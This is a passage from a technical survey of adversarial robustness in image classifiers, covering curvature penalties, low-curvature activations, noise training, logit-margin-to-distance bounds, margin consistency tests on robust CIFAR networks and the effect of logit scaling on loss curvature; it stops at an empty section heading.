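The Hessian of the loss mixes the curvature of the network with that of softmax and cross-entropy. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, work with the logits instead. Let $f(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of one rival. The rival catches up when $f$ reaches zero. If the Hessian of $f$ has a norm of at most $K$ everywhere within a distance $R$ of the image, then for every perturbation $\delta$ no longer than $R$,

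$$f(x+\delta) \ge f(x) - \|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|\delta\| - \tfrac{K}{2}\|\delta\|^2$$

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the same formula as the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with $f(x)$ in place of the slack and $K$ in place of $\nu$. With several rival classes, one repeats the calculation for each and takes the smallest distance. Only the difference between the two logits enters the bound, so both can be strongly curved without weakening it, as long as they curve in the same way.

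Because $K$ now covers a whole region, the bound holds for the network itself and not only for a quadratic model of it. Proving a value for $K$ therefore gives a *certificate*, a guarantee that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance. Suppose that $f(x) = 2$, the gradient norm is 1 and $R$ is large enough. The certified distance is 2 if $K$ is close to zero and 1.24 if $K$ is 1. If $K$ is really 1 but the smallest provable value is 100, the certified distance shrinks to 0.19. ReLU networks have no finite $K$ in any region that contains a kink, so this approach needs smooth activations.

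Singla and Feizi proposed second-order certificates in 2020. Singla, Singla and colleagues note in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) that these certificates tend to be loose. This may be because the layer-by-layer curvature bounds described earlier multiply worst cases that need not occur together.

Mustafa and colleagues use the bound to design a penalty rather than to certify their networks. The penalty is on the gradient and the Hessian norm of $f$ for every rival class. Searching a whole region during training would be too slow, so they measure the Hessian only at the image and assume it stays about the same nearby. They use ten steps of gradient ascent to find the direction in which the Hessian is largest, and Hessian-vector products to keep the computation manageable.

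Mustafa and colleagues compared their Hessian penalty with a penalty on the gradient alone, which makes their test better suited than CURE to isolating the effect of curvature. They ran two PGD attacks on each network, with 50 steps and ten random restarts, and used the lower accuracy. On MNIST (handwritten digits), both penalties and adversarial training were effective up to a perturbation size of 4.0. At larger sizes, the Hessian penalty gave higher accuracy than the gradient penalty. On Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), the Hessian penalty again improved on the gradient penalty, but adversarial training was better than both up to size 4.0. Curvature thus had some effect of its own, at least on simple images, though Mustafa and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary.

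### Low-curvature activations in adversarial training

If lower curvature makes networks more robust in general, reducing it further should also help networks that already undergo adversarial training. Singla and colleagues reduced it through the activation function. For a network with one hidden layer and output $w_2^\top\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation, the input Hessian of the output is

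$$W_1^\top \operatorname{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. The second derivative $\sigma''$ appears as a factor, so an activation that bends less gives a less curved network if the weights stay the same. Among the adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, those with higher-curvature activations also tended to have larger top eigenvalues of the input Hessian on test images.

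Their clearest test uses the activation $x/(1+e^{-\beta x})$. Its largest second derivative is $\beta/2$, and it approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs using a ten-step attack at 8/255, then evaluated it using a 20-step attack with five restarts.

| $\beta$ | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
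|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

Robust accuracy on test images rose with the curvature of the activation, by more than five points over the whole range. A simple reading of the quadratic bounds predicts the opposite. The gap between training and test images shrank from 38.6 points to 1.8 at low curvature, but this was because the network did worse on the training images. Clean test accuracy also fell, from 83.6% at $\beta = 10$ to 73.6% at $\beta = 0.5$. When the activation hardly bends, the network is too close to linear to fit the data well.

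Low curvature reduced *robust overfitting*, the decline in robust test accuracy when adversarial training goes on for too long. On CIFAR-100, the network with $\beta = 1$ finished training with 24.3% robust test accuracy, while a ReLU network finished with 18.8%. Early stopping based on held-out images removed this advantage, and the two networks reached 25.8% and 25.9%. The effect does not require a smooth activation. A variant of ReLU that halves negative values instead of replacing them with zero has a milder kink, and it reduced the accuracy gap between training and test images on CIFAR-10 from 33.0 points to 4.0. Its robust test accuracy was slightly lower, at 48.7% compared with 49.5% for ReLU.

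These results fit the view that curvature measures how flexible a network is. A network without adversarial training has far more curvature than it needs, and removing some of it improves robustness if the loss also becomes less steep. After adversarial training, reducing curvature further can remove capacity the network uses to separate the classes.

### Training with random noise

Random noise can also lower curvature, without any explicit penalty. If $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, the gradient term of the quadratic model averages to zero, and

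$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\varepsilon) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H)$$

Minimizing the loss on noisy copies of an image therefore resembles minimizing the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the trace.

Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, extend this idea to the features that enter the last layer. Their method pulls the features of noisy images towards the cluster of clean images from the same class, and pushes the clusters away from the decision boundaries. Suppose that noise moves an image's features by at most $\delta$ with probability $\eta$. Under the quadratic model, they prove that

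$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \le \frac{8}{\sigma^4}\Big(\eta\,W^2\delta^2 + 4(1-\eta)\,Z^2\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the input Hessian, $W$ is the length of the longest row of last-layer weights and $Z$ is a limit on the size of the logits. Stable features thus imply low curvature. The bound is loose for realistic values, however. With $\sigma = 0.06$, logits between −10 and 10 and only 1% of noisy copies straying further than $\delta$, the second term alone allows a Frobenius norm of about 1,570.

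In their CIFAR-10 experiments, a ResNet-18 trained with noise of standard deviation 0.06 was tested on images with slightly stronger noise, 16/255. Their method reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training, and both scored about 92.7% on clean images. Training on a plain mixture of clean and noisy images already reached 90.1% under noise, but only 91.5% on clean images. Input curvature was lower with their method than with ordinary training or the plain mixture. However, the curvature comparison leaves out the 10% of test images with the highest curvature for each network, which may be the images whose predictions an attacker could change most easily.

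Nguyen and colleagues also drew ten noisy versions of each test image and counted how many the network classified correctly. Average curvature fell strongly as the count rose. Some of this correlation may reflect ordinary mistakes, because an image that the network gets wrong without noise will usually have a low count too. Their main tests use Gaussian noise, hidden patches and reduced resolution, not the worst-case perturbations that an attacker would choose.

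### Memorized and mislabelled images

A rival interpretation is that high curvature marks images the network has had to memorize. Garg and colleagues could pick out deliberately mislabelled training images by their curvature. They also compared curvature with an independent measure of memorization from Feldman and Zhang, who had trained thousands of networks with different images left out and recorded how much the prediction for each image depended on its presence in the training set. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 for CIFAR-100, 0.72 for ImageNet, and 0.90 for the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images.

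Those cosine similarities are weaker evidence than they appear, because even unrelated lists of mostly positive numbers tend to have high cosine similarity. For example, two unrelated lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The baseline is lower for memorization scores, which are less evenly spread, but a rank correlation would be easier to interpret.

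The images themselves provide better evidence. Of the 60 CIFAR-100 training images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels, such as the same photograph labelled once as "girl" and once as "baby". On ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 belonged to such pairs. Other high-curvature images were wrongly labelled, ambiguous or unusual. Using curvature to find wrong labels works less well when they are common. When the share of wrong labels in CIFAR-10 rose from 1% to 10%, the method's success rate at telling a mislabelled image from a correctly labelled one fell from about 97% to 92.9%, slightly below the 93.4% of an existing method based on predicted probabilities.

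Duplicate images with conflicting labels probably have high curvature because of the shape of the cross-entropy loss. A network cannot be confident in two different labels for the same image, and the factor $p(1-p)$ in the two-class Hessian is largest when the probabilities are evenly split. High curvature in these cases reflects the conflicting labels in the dataset more than a weakness in the network.

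A network's prediction can be fragile on an image it has memorized. If the network fits a wrong label, its prediction must change within a short distance of the image, because correctly labelled images of the same kind surround it. The loss rises steeply as the input moves away from the image, and the input margin is small. The same may be true of a correctly labelled image of a rare handbag, because few training images are similar to it.

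The two interpretations lead to different conclusions when researchers compare networks by their average curvature on training images. If 1% of the images are mislabelled and have 100 times the typical curvature, they roughly double the average. A network that does not memorize them will have a much lower average, even if its predictions for ordinary images are no harder to change.

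## How the prediction margin relates to the distance from the decision boundary

To obtain a certificate, Mustafa and colleagues converted the gap between two logits into a distance, using the gap's gradient and curvature. The gap alone is not enough because logits have no fixed relation to pixels. An invisible perturbation might overturn a predicted margin of 5 in one network but shift the logits by only 0.1 in another, and a network can enlarge all its margins by scaling up its logits.

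Researchers convert a logit margin into a distance in three main ways. They divide the margin by the fastest rate at which it could fall as the image changes, divide it by the rate at which it falls near the image, or measure the distance to the decision boundary in the space of features that enter the last layer.

### Dividing by the fastest possible change

Suppose a network's margin can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance the image moves. An image with a margin of 4 is then at least 2 units from the decision boundary. If another network's margin can change by up to 24 per unit, a margin of 12 guarantees a distance of only 0.5, so the larger margin gives the weaker guarantee.

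Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive this rate from the network's *Lipschitz constant* $\kappa$, the largest possible ratio between the distance that the list of logits moves and the distance that the image moves. If a perturbation changes the winning logit by $a$ and a rival's by $b$, the gap between them shrinks by at most $|a|+|b|$, while the list of logits moves by at least $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The first quantity is never more than $\sqrt2$ times the second. The margin $M(x)$ can therefore shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,\kappa$ per unit of distance, which gives

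$$d_{\text{in}}(x) \ge \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,\kappa}$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ cannot be smaller in general. If the panda's logits change from 5, 3 and 0 to 4, 4 and 0, the logit vector moves by $\sqrt2$ and the margin shrinks by 2, which is $\sqrt2$ times as much. *FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on foundation models, has a related lemma that bounds the change in each logit separately. The prediction stays the same if every logit changes by less than half the margin. For the panda, half the margin is 1.

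Finding $\kappa$ exactly is intractable for deep networks, so Tsuzuku and colleagues bound it layer by layer. The constants multiply when one layer follows another, and add when a network sums the outputs of two branches. The bound is calculated once per network, and each certificate then takes a single division. However, like the layer-by-layer bounds on curvature, this bound can be very loose. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if the network as a whole stretches distances by much less.

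After ordinary training, a small network for handwritten digits had a layer-by-layer bound about 40 times the steepest slope found anywhere. The median certified distance was 0.012, compared with a median adversarial perturbation of 0.97. Using the steepest slope near each image instead of the steepest slope anywhere would have tightened the bound by another 13%, but the perturbations found by the DeepFool attack would still have been 1.8 times as large as the resulting distances. In an adversarially trained network, that ratio was more than 2.4.

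Lipschitz-margin training makes the guarantee much tighter. It adds $\sqrt2\,c\,\kappa$ to every logit except the correct one, where $c$ is the distance to be certified. The network can then achieve a low loss only if its margin exceeds that amount, so scaling up the logits no longer helps. With this training, the median certified distance on the digits rose to 1.02, more than the median distance at which DeepFool fooled the ordinary network.

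On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, a 16-layer network trained this way kept 55.1% accuracy under an attack of $\ell_2$ size 0.5, compared with 21.0% for a standard network. Clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. The certificate covered distances of only about 0.03 for a typical image, so even for this network the bound greatly understates how far most images are from the boundary.

A *local* Lipschitz constant, which covers only a ball of radius $r$ around the image, gives a tighter bound. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, use an earlier result of this kind:

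$$d_{\text{in}}(x) \ge \min\left\{\min_{k\neq\hat y}\frac{z_{\hat y}(x)-z_k(x)}{\kappa_k},\; r\right\}$$

Here $\kappa_k$ is the fastest rate at which the gap to class $k$ can change within the ball. The bound cannot exceed the ball's radius $r$, because the gap might fall faster outside the ball. For example, dividing a gap of 4 by a rate of 0.5 gives 8, but if the ball has radius 1, the guarantee extends only to a distance of 1. Wu and Yu estimate $\kappa_k$ from the gradients at many random points in the ball. These points can miss the place where the gap changes fastest, so the distances they calculate are not guaranteed.

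One can also measure how far the logits move in practice. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, apply six mild transformations, such as a slight rotation, blur or JPEG compression, to a set of calibration images. For each image they record $\sqrt2$ times the largest movement of its logits, and they choose a threshold that exceeds about 95% of these values. They certify a new image if its margin exceeds the threshold. If new images resemble the calibration images, the probability that an image is certified and still changes class under one of the six transformations is at most 5%. This guarantee held in all 84 of their runs.

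This method needs neither labels nor a Lipschitz constant, but its 5% limit applies to all images, not only to those that receive a certificate. If only 10% of images receive one, up to half of those could change class without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the mild changes used in calibration, not the worst perturbation an attacker could find.

### Dividing by the local slope

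A cheaper estimate uses only the slope at the image itself. For each rival class $k$, one divides the gap by the length of its gradient, then takes the smallest result:

$$d_{\text{lin}}(x) = \min_{k\neq\hat y}\frac{z_{\hat y}(x)-z_k(x)}{\|\nabla z_{\hat y}(x)-\nabla z_k(x)\|}$$

For $\ell_2$ perturbations, the gradient's length is its Euclidean norm. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, it is the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives, because an attacker can change every pixel value at once. The class with the nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. A class that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 1 is at a distance of $2/1 = 2$, while a class that trails by 3 with a gradient of length 6 is at a distance of only $3/6 = 0.5$.

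This *linearised distance* is exact for a linear classifier. For other networks it can be larger or smaller than the true distance. Suppose the margin is 2 and falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of distance, but a ReLU unit switches on at a distance of 0.01 and the rate becomes 10. The linearised distance is 20, while the true distance is 0.21. If the two rates are swapped, the linearised distance is 0.2 and the true distance is 19. Overestimates are more dangerous because they make a fragile prediction look safe. Gradient masking can produce them.

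Repeating the calculation reduces the error. *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) describes how DeepFool moves the image by the linearised distance against the gradient of the margin, computes a new gradient there, and repeats these steps until the prediction changes. Suppose the margin at distance $t$ along the path is $4 - 4t + 0.75t^2$. The first step has length 1 and leaves a margin of 0.75. The next two steps have lengths 0.3 and 0.033, for a total of 1.333, very close to the true distance of 4/3.

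In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the attack succeeded within three steps on every MNIST image with a small network, and within six steps on 99.63% of ImageNet images with a ResNet-18. As with any successful attack, the final distance is only an upper bound on the input margin.

### Distance among the features

Because the last layer is linear in the feature vector $\mathbf{h}$, distances in the space of features have an exact formula. Let $w_i$ be the last-layer weights for the predicted class $i$ and $w_j$ those for a rival $j$. The boundary between the two classes is a flat surface, and the Euclidean distance from $\mathbf{h}$ to it is

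$$d_{ij} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

The panda image has logits of 5 for panda, 3 for wombat and 0 for ostrich. If the weights for panda and wombat are 1 apart, the boundary with wombat is at a distance of 2. If the weights for panda and ostrich are 5 apart, the boundary with ostrich is at a distance of only 1, although ostrich has the lowest logit.

Such reversals cannot occur if the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart. When every $\|w_i - w_j\|$ equals a constant $C$, the distance to the nearest boundary is the predicted margin divided by $C$. Ngnawé and colleagues rely on this *equidistance assumption*. When they replaced the raw margin with the exact feature distance, the rank correlation with the input margin changed by at most 0.04, and hardly at all for CIFAR-100 networks.

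Distance in input space is harder to estimate than distance in feature space. Yan and colleagues point out that the earlier layers distort distances, so a large margin in feature space need not mean a large margin in input space. Bounding the input margin requires the Lipschitz constant of those layers, which makes the bound loose, as described above. The nearest boundary point in feature space may also not correspond to any image.

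### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues avoid the conversion by asking only for the right order. They call a network *margin-consistent* if, for every pair of images $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff M(x_1) \le M(x_2)$$

For the prediction margin to substitute for distance from the decision boundary, the image with the smaller prediction margin in any pair must also be closer to the boundary. The relation between margin and distance can be nonlinear, and its exact formula can be unknown.

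Margin consistency is provably necessary and sufficient for detecting fragile predictions with a threshold on the predicted margin. An image is fragile if its input margin is at most $\varepsilon$, and robust otherwise. If a network is margin-consistent, then for every $\varepsilon$ some threshold on the predicted margin separates the fragile images in a finite set from the robust ones. One such threshold is the predicted margin of the fragile image with the largest input margin. Every other fragile image has a predicted margin no larger than this, and every robust image has a larger one.

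The converse holds too. Suppose image A has an input margin of 0.02 and a predicted margin of 3, while image B has an input margin of 0.05 and a predicted margin of 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, A is fragile and B is robust, but any threshold high enough to flag A also flags B. A single pair whose order differs between the two margins therefore rules out perfect detection at some $\varepsilon$.

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that a network is margin-consistent. If the margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, images at distances of 1 and 2 from the boundary can have margins of up to 10 and 20. Margins of 8 and 3 are within these limits, but the image closer to the boundary then has the larger margin. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest a stronger condition, that the layers before the last preserve distances towards the boundary up to a constant factor. In support, they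 found that an image's distance from the boundary correlates with how far the features move between the image and its nearest adversarial example, and that this movement correlates with the prediction margin.

### The test on robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They used only robust networks because nearly every image is fragile in an ordinary network, which leaves few robust images to distinguish from the fragile ones.

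To estimate the input margins, they ran the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) on all 10,000 test images without limiting the perturbation size. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The distances it finds are again upper bounds, so the researchers compared each network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so the estimates seem reasonably accurate, at least near 8/255.

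They measured agreement between the two rankings with the Kendall correlation $\tau$, which is the share of image pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order. They then used the predicted margin to detect fragile images. The AUROC is the probability that a random fragile image has a smaller predicted margin than a random robust one, so random guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the share of robust images flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

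| Networks | Perturbation size | Kendall $\tau$ | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 17 others | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.68–0.82 | 93.0–97.9% | 13.3–32.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.74–0.85 | 94.4–98.0% | 12.4–30.4% |
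| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0.66–0.80 | 95.6–99.0% | 5.5–21.9% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 0.63–0.78 | 91.0–96.3% | 24.9–36.5% |

The highest correlation is 0.86 in the paper's text but 0.85 in its table. The last two rows come from a smaller follow-up experiment, which used 1,000 images for ImageNet.

For 30 of the 32 main networks, the predicted margin was thus a good but imperfect guide to fragility. In a set of 1,000 images, half of them fragile, a threshold that flags 475 of the fragile images would also flag between about 60 and 165 of the robust ones. That is accurate enough for choosing which images to examine more closely, but it would still miss one in 20 fragile images.

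The two exceptions are surprising because Ding and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2023) trained them specifically to enlarge input margins. Low robustness does not explain the poor ranking, since the network of Xu and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 63.9%, while the least robust network in the test has 19.0% and a correlation of 0.83. Training for larger input margins does not always lead to a poor ranking either, because another network by Ding and colleagues, trained for $\ell_2$ perturbations, reached a correlation of 0.66. One possible explanation is that training which rewards distance directly does less to make the logits reflect that distance.

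The features of these two networks still contain information about the input margin. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from them. It had five layers of 512 units, and they used 5,000 training images, holding out 1,000 of these for validation. Replacing the raw margin with this network's output, the *pseudo-margin*, raised the correlation with the input margin from 0.28 to 0.57 for the network of Ding and colleagues and from 0.43 to 0.62 for that of Xu and colleagues. The false alarm rates fell to 51.1% and 33.0%, respectively. Both correlations were still lower than those of the other CIFAR-10 networks, which used raw margins and no extra training.

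### Where the ranking may fail

Ngnawé and colleagues measured the correlations on unmodified test images from the same source as the training data. They leave other kinds of images to future work, including images designed to evade the detector. But they did check the adversarial examples from their FAB attack. In every network, 99% of these had margins below the detection threshold, so the detector would have flagged them.

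Attacked images made with FAB are easy to detect by their margin because FAB looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, where margins are close to zero. Other attacks can move further past the boundary. When Kalita and Singh used PGD with a perturbation size of 2/255, softmax confidence separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of only 0.37. A value below 0.5 suggests that the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones. Checking whether the prediction survived mild changes to the image worked better, with an AUROC of 0.83. An attacker who also optimized for stability could evade this check, but with a much lower success rate. A large margin on an attacked image may therefore correctly indicate that the prediction is hard to change, even though the prediction is wrong.

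Very long training could be another problem. If training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class tend to converge towards a single point, which is called *neural collapse*. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that margin consistency could then disappear, because the differences within a class contain the information about distance from the decision boundary. In practice, the collapse is never quite complete.

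Verifying margin consistency also requires attacks that succeed on enough images. If gradient masking made the FAB attack overestimate the input margins, the correlation would be computed between the predicted margin and the wrong distances. Even a correct input margin gives only the distance to the nearest misclassified point. Two images at the same distance from the boundary can differ greatly in how much of their surroundings the network misclassifies.

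### Minimum and average margin

Wu and Yu use two margins to describe a whole dataset. The *minimum margin* is the smallest distance from any image to the decision boundary (negative if the network misclassifies the image), and the *average margin* is the mean distance over all images. They argue that ordinary training trades a smaller average margin for a larger minimum margin.

The boundary with the largest average margin can pass close to some images. Suppose each image has two pixels, and one class has nine images at $(10, 1)$ and one at $(0.5, 2)$. The other class has the same points with their signs reversed, so the boundary is a straight line through the origin. The line with the largest minimum margin is 2.06 from the single image and 3.40 from the other nine, for an average margin of 3.26. The line with the largest average margin is 10.05 from the nine but only 0.74 from the single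 image, for an average of 9.12.

Wu and Yu observed the same conflict when they trained logistic regression to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In theory, gradient descent approaches the line with the largest minimum margin in this case, and all the distances can be computed exactly. The minimum margin rose during training while the average margin fell, and both trends continued after the training error reached zero. They found the same pattern for logistic regression and two neural networks on CIFAR-10, where they had to estimate the distances. They do not claim that the conflict is inevitable, and it can be absent on symmetric datasets.

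They regard the average margin as the better indicator of robustness, but whether it is depends on the size of the perturbation. In the example, the first line protects all ten images against perturbations of length 1 but none against perturbations of length 5. The second protects nine images at both lengths. Robust accuracy depends on the share of images that are correctly classified and lie beyond a given distance from the boundary, which neither summary measures. For accuracy on new images, Yan and colleagues put more weight on the smallest distances, because an average gives images far from the boundary as much influence as those close to it.

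To raise the average margin, Wu and Yu add a reward for larger margins among the features and a penalty that keeps each layer from stretching distances. They cap the reward so that a few distant images cannot dominate it. In a fully connected network for CIFAR-10, accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.4 rose from 10.0% to 35.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 54.0% to 50.4%. With the penalty alone, accuracy under attack was 32.6%, so most of the gain came from slowing the change in the logits and only a little from enlarging the margin.

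Some of the other results are less convincing. A convolutional network for handwritten digits kept 97.9% accuracy at size 0.5 and 97.3% at size 2.0. Such a small decline over a fourfold increase in size may be due to gradient masking.

The full distribution of margins can reveal problems that an average hides. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) examined four methods that concentrate adversarial training on images near the decision boundary. Most of them beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD but did worse under AutoAttack. On perturbed CIFAR-10 training images, ordinary adversarial training produced two groups, one with small true margins and one with large, while the four methods produced a single peak near zero. These methods had shrunk the margins of the easy images without enlarging those of the difficult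 ones.

This diagnosis compares logit margins between networks, so differences in logit scale could have produced part of the pattern. One of the four methods comes from Ding and colleagues, whose network did very poorly at ranking images in the test of margin consistency. The AutoAttack results are important evidence because they do not depend on logit scale. Kanai and colleagues also recognize that Lipschitz constants matter. Their guarantee requires the margin to exceed $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the correct class's constant and the largest constant among the other classes, and they estimate how many images fail to meet this condition under each method.

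### Ranking images and comparing networks

If a network is close to margin-consistent, one forward pass per image is enough to decide which images to attack, verify or show to a person first. The margins also reduce the computation needed to estimate robust accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues attack a random sample of 500 test images and choose the margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy on that sample. They then estimate robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images by counting those that are correctly classified and have a margin above the threshold. For most networks, attacking 300 images was enough to bring the average error below two percentage points. The two networks with weak margin consistency had much larger errors.

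A margin threshold set for one network can't be reused for another. To catch 95% of the images that are fragile at 8/255, the threshold had to be 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 for another. An image with a margin of 5 would be classed as robust in the first network and fragile in the second. The network with the higher threshold was less robust, with a robust accuracy of 36.9% compared with 51.1%. Anyone who retrains a network therefore has to attack a new sample of images and set the threshold again.

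Training a network to have larger logit margins does not necessarily move inputs farther from the decision boundary. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) treats larger logit margins as a sign of more confident and robust predictions, and penalizes true margins below 1. If the logits change quickly with the input, a margin of 1 may correspond to a tiny distance from the boundary. The margin penalty does not limit how quickly the logits change, but the method also penalizes changes in the prediction under perturbation, which helps to limit it.

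To compare networks, Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, divide the change in the margin under attack by the original margin. With $n$ pixel values, a perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ size $\varepsilon$ and an average slope of magnitude $m$, this is approximately

$$r = \frac{\varepsilon\, m\, n}{M(x)}$$

An attack is expected to succeed when $r$ reaches 1. For CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation size of 8/255, a margin of 2 with an average slope of 0.01 gives $r = 0.48$. A margin of 12 with an average slope of 0.1 gives $r = 0.80$, so the image with the larger margin is closer to changing class. Since $\varepsilon$ and $n$ are the same for all networks in a comparison, Wang and Loog report only $m/M(x)$, which they call the *magnitude-margin ratio*. It is inversely proportional to the linearised $\ell_\infty$ distance, and multiplying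 all the logits by ten leaves it unchanged.

They used the ratio to evaluate softRmax, a replacement for softmax whose probabilities depend on powers of distances instead of exponentials. The ratio was lower with softRmax than with softmax on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step attack of size 0.1 rose from 10.4% to 44.3%, and clean accuracy barely changed.

Part of that gain probably does not come from a larger input margin. For eight of the ten MNIST classes, an attack that moved images towards the average image of another class did more damage to the softRmax network than a gradient-based attack with full access to it. Wang and Loog attribute this to softRmax drawing gradient-based attacks away from the decision boundary. They deny that this is gradient masking, but it has a similar effect.

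Like the linearised distance, the magnitude-margin ratio uses the slope at a single point. It corrects for the scale of the logits but cannot detect a steep drop in the margin a short distance away. Comparing networks therefore still requires attacks, including some that do not follow the gradient, with the same norm and perturbation size for each network.

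## Why confident predictions make the loss look flat

Multiplying every logit of a network by five leaves its predicted classes and input margins unchanged but makes its prediction margins five times as large. It also changes the curvature of the loss, usually lowering it for confident predictions. A network can therefore look better on both measures without being any harder to attack.

### How the margin enters the curvature

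With two classes, the cross-entropy loss has slope $-(1-p)$ and second derivative $p(1-p)$ with respect to the true margin $m$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. The second derivative is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.105 at 2, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. For large margins it is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, so each additional unit of margin divides it by about 2.7.

Let $a$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to the image. By the chain rule, the input Hessian of the loss is

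$$H = p(1-p)\,aa^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla^2 m$$

Both coefficients shrink like $e^{-m}$ when the network is confident and right. The loss is then almost flat near the image even if the margin curves strongly, because the margin's curvature is multiplied by $1-p$, which is close to zero. The first coefficient also approaches zero when the network is confident and wrong. In a ReLU network, $\nabla^2 m$ is zero away from the kinks, so the loss near a confident mistake also has almost no curvature, although its slope is steep.

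With more than two classes, the matrix $A = \operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ replaces $p(1-p)$. Morosini and colleagues prove that its top eigenvalue is at most $2(1-p_{\max})$, where $p_{\max}$ is the confidence. The eigenvalue is therefore also at most $2(K-1)e^{-\hat m}$ for $K$ classes and a predicted margin of $\hat m$. For the panda logits 5, 3 and 0, the eigenvalue is 0.21 and the two bounds are 0.25 and 0.54. Multiplying the logits by five lowers the first bound to 0.00009.

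### One point at distance 2

Take a linear classifier whose logit is $s$ times the signed distance from the decision boundary, and a correctly classified point at distance 2. The margin is $2s$, the gradient of the loss has length $s(1-p)$ and the input curvature is $s^2p(1-p)$. The gradient is parallel to the direction of greatest curvature, so the upper and lower bounds of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues coincide and their quadratic model predicts a single distance. For $s=1$ the slack, the amount by which the loss must rise, is 0.566, and the predicted distance is

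$$\frac{0.119}{0.105}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\times 0.105\times 0.566}{0.119^2}}-1\right) \approx 2.34$$

The same calculation for other slopes gives:

| Slope $s$ | Margin | Gradient norm | Input curvature | Predicted distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.134 | 0.049 | 2.05 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 2.34 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 3.89 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00023 | 0.0011 | 34.7 | 2 |

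Raising the slope from 1 to 5 multiplies the margin by five, divides the curvature by 93, and increases the predicted distance from 2.34 to about 35. But the boundary and all decisions stay the same, and the same perturbation of length 2 still reaches the boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that, in their bounds, lower curvature means greater robustness when the other quantities stay fixed. The example is consistent with this because rescaling the logits also changes the gradient and the slack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness, and the gradient in the example shrinks by a factor of more than 500.

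Sharpness falls even further than input curvature. If the input is the single number 2 and the weight is $s$, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is $4p(1-p)$, which lacks the factor $s^2$ found in the input curvature. It drops from 0.42 to 0.00018, a factor of about 2,300. Normalized curvature, the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm, equals $sp$ and rises from 0.88 to 5.0, which wrongly suggests that the point has become more fragile. The linearised distance, the margin divided by its slope, is 2 in every row.

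### Where the quadratic model goes wrong

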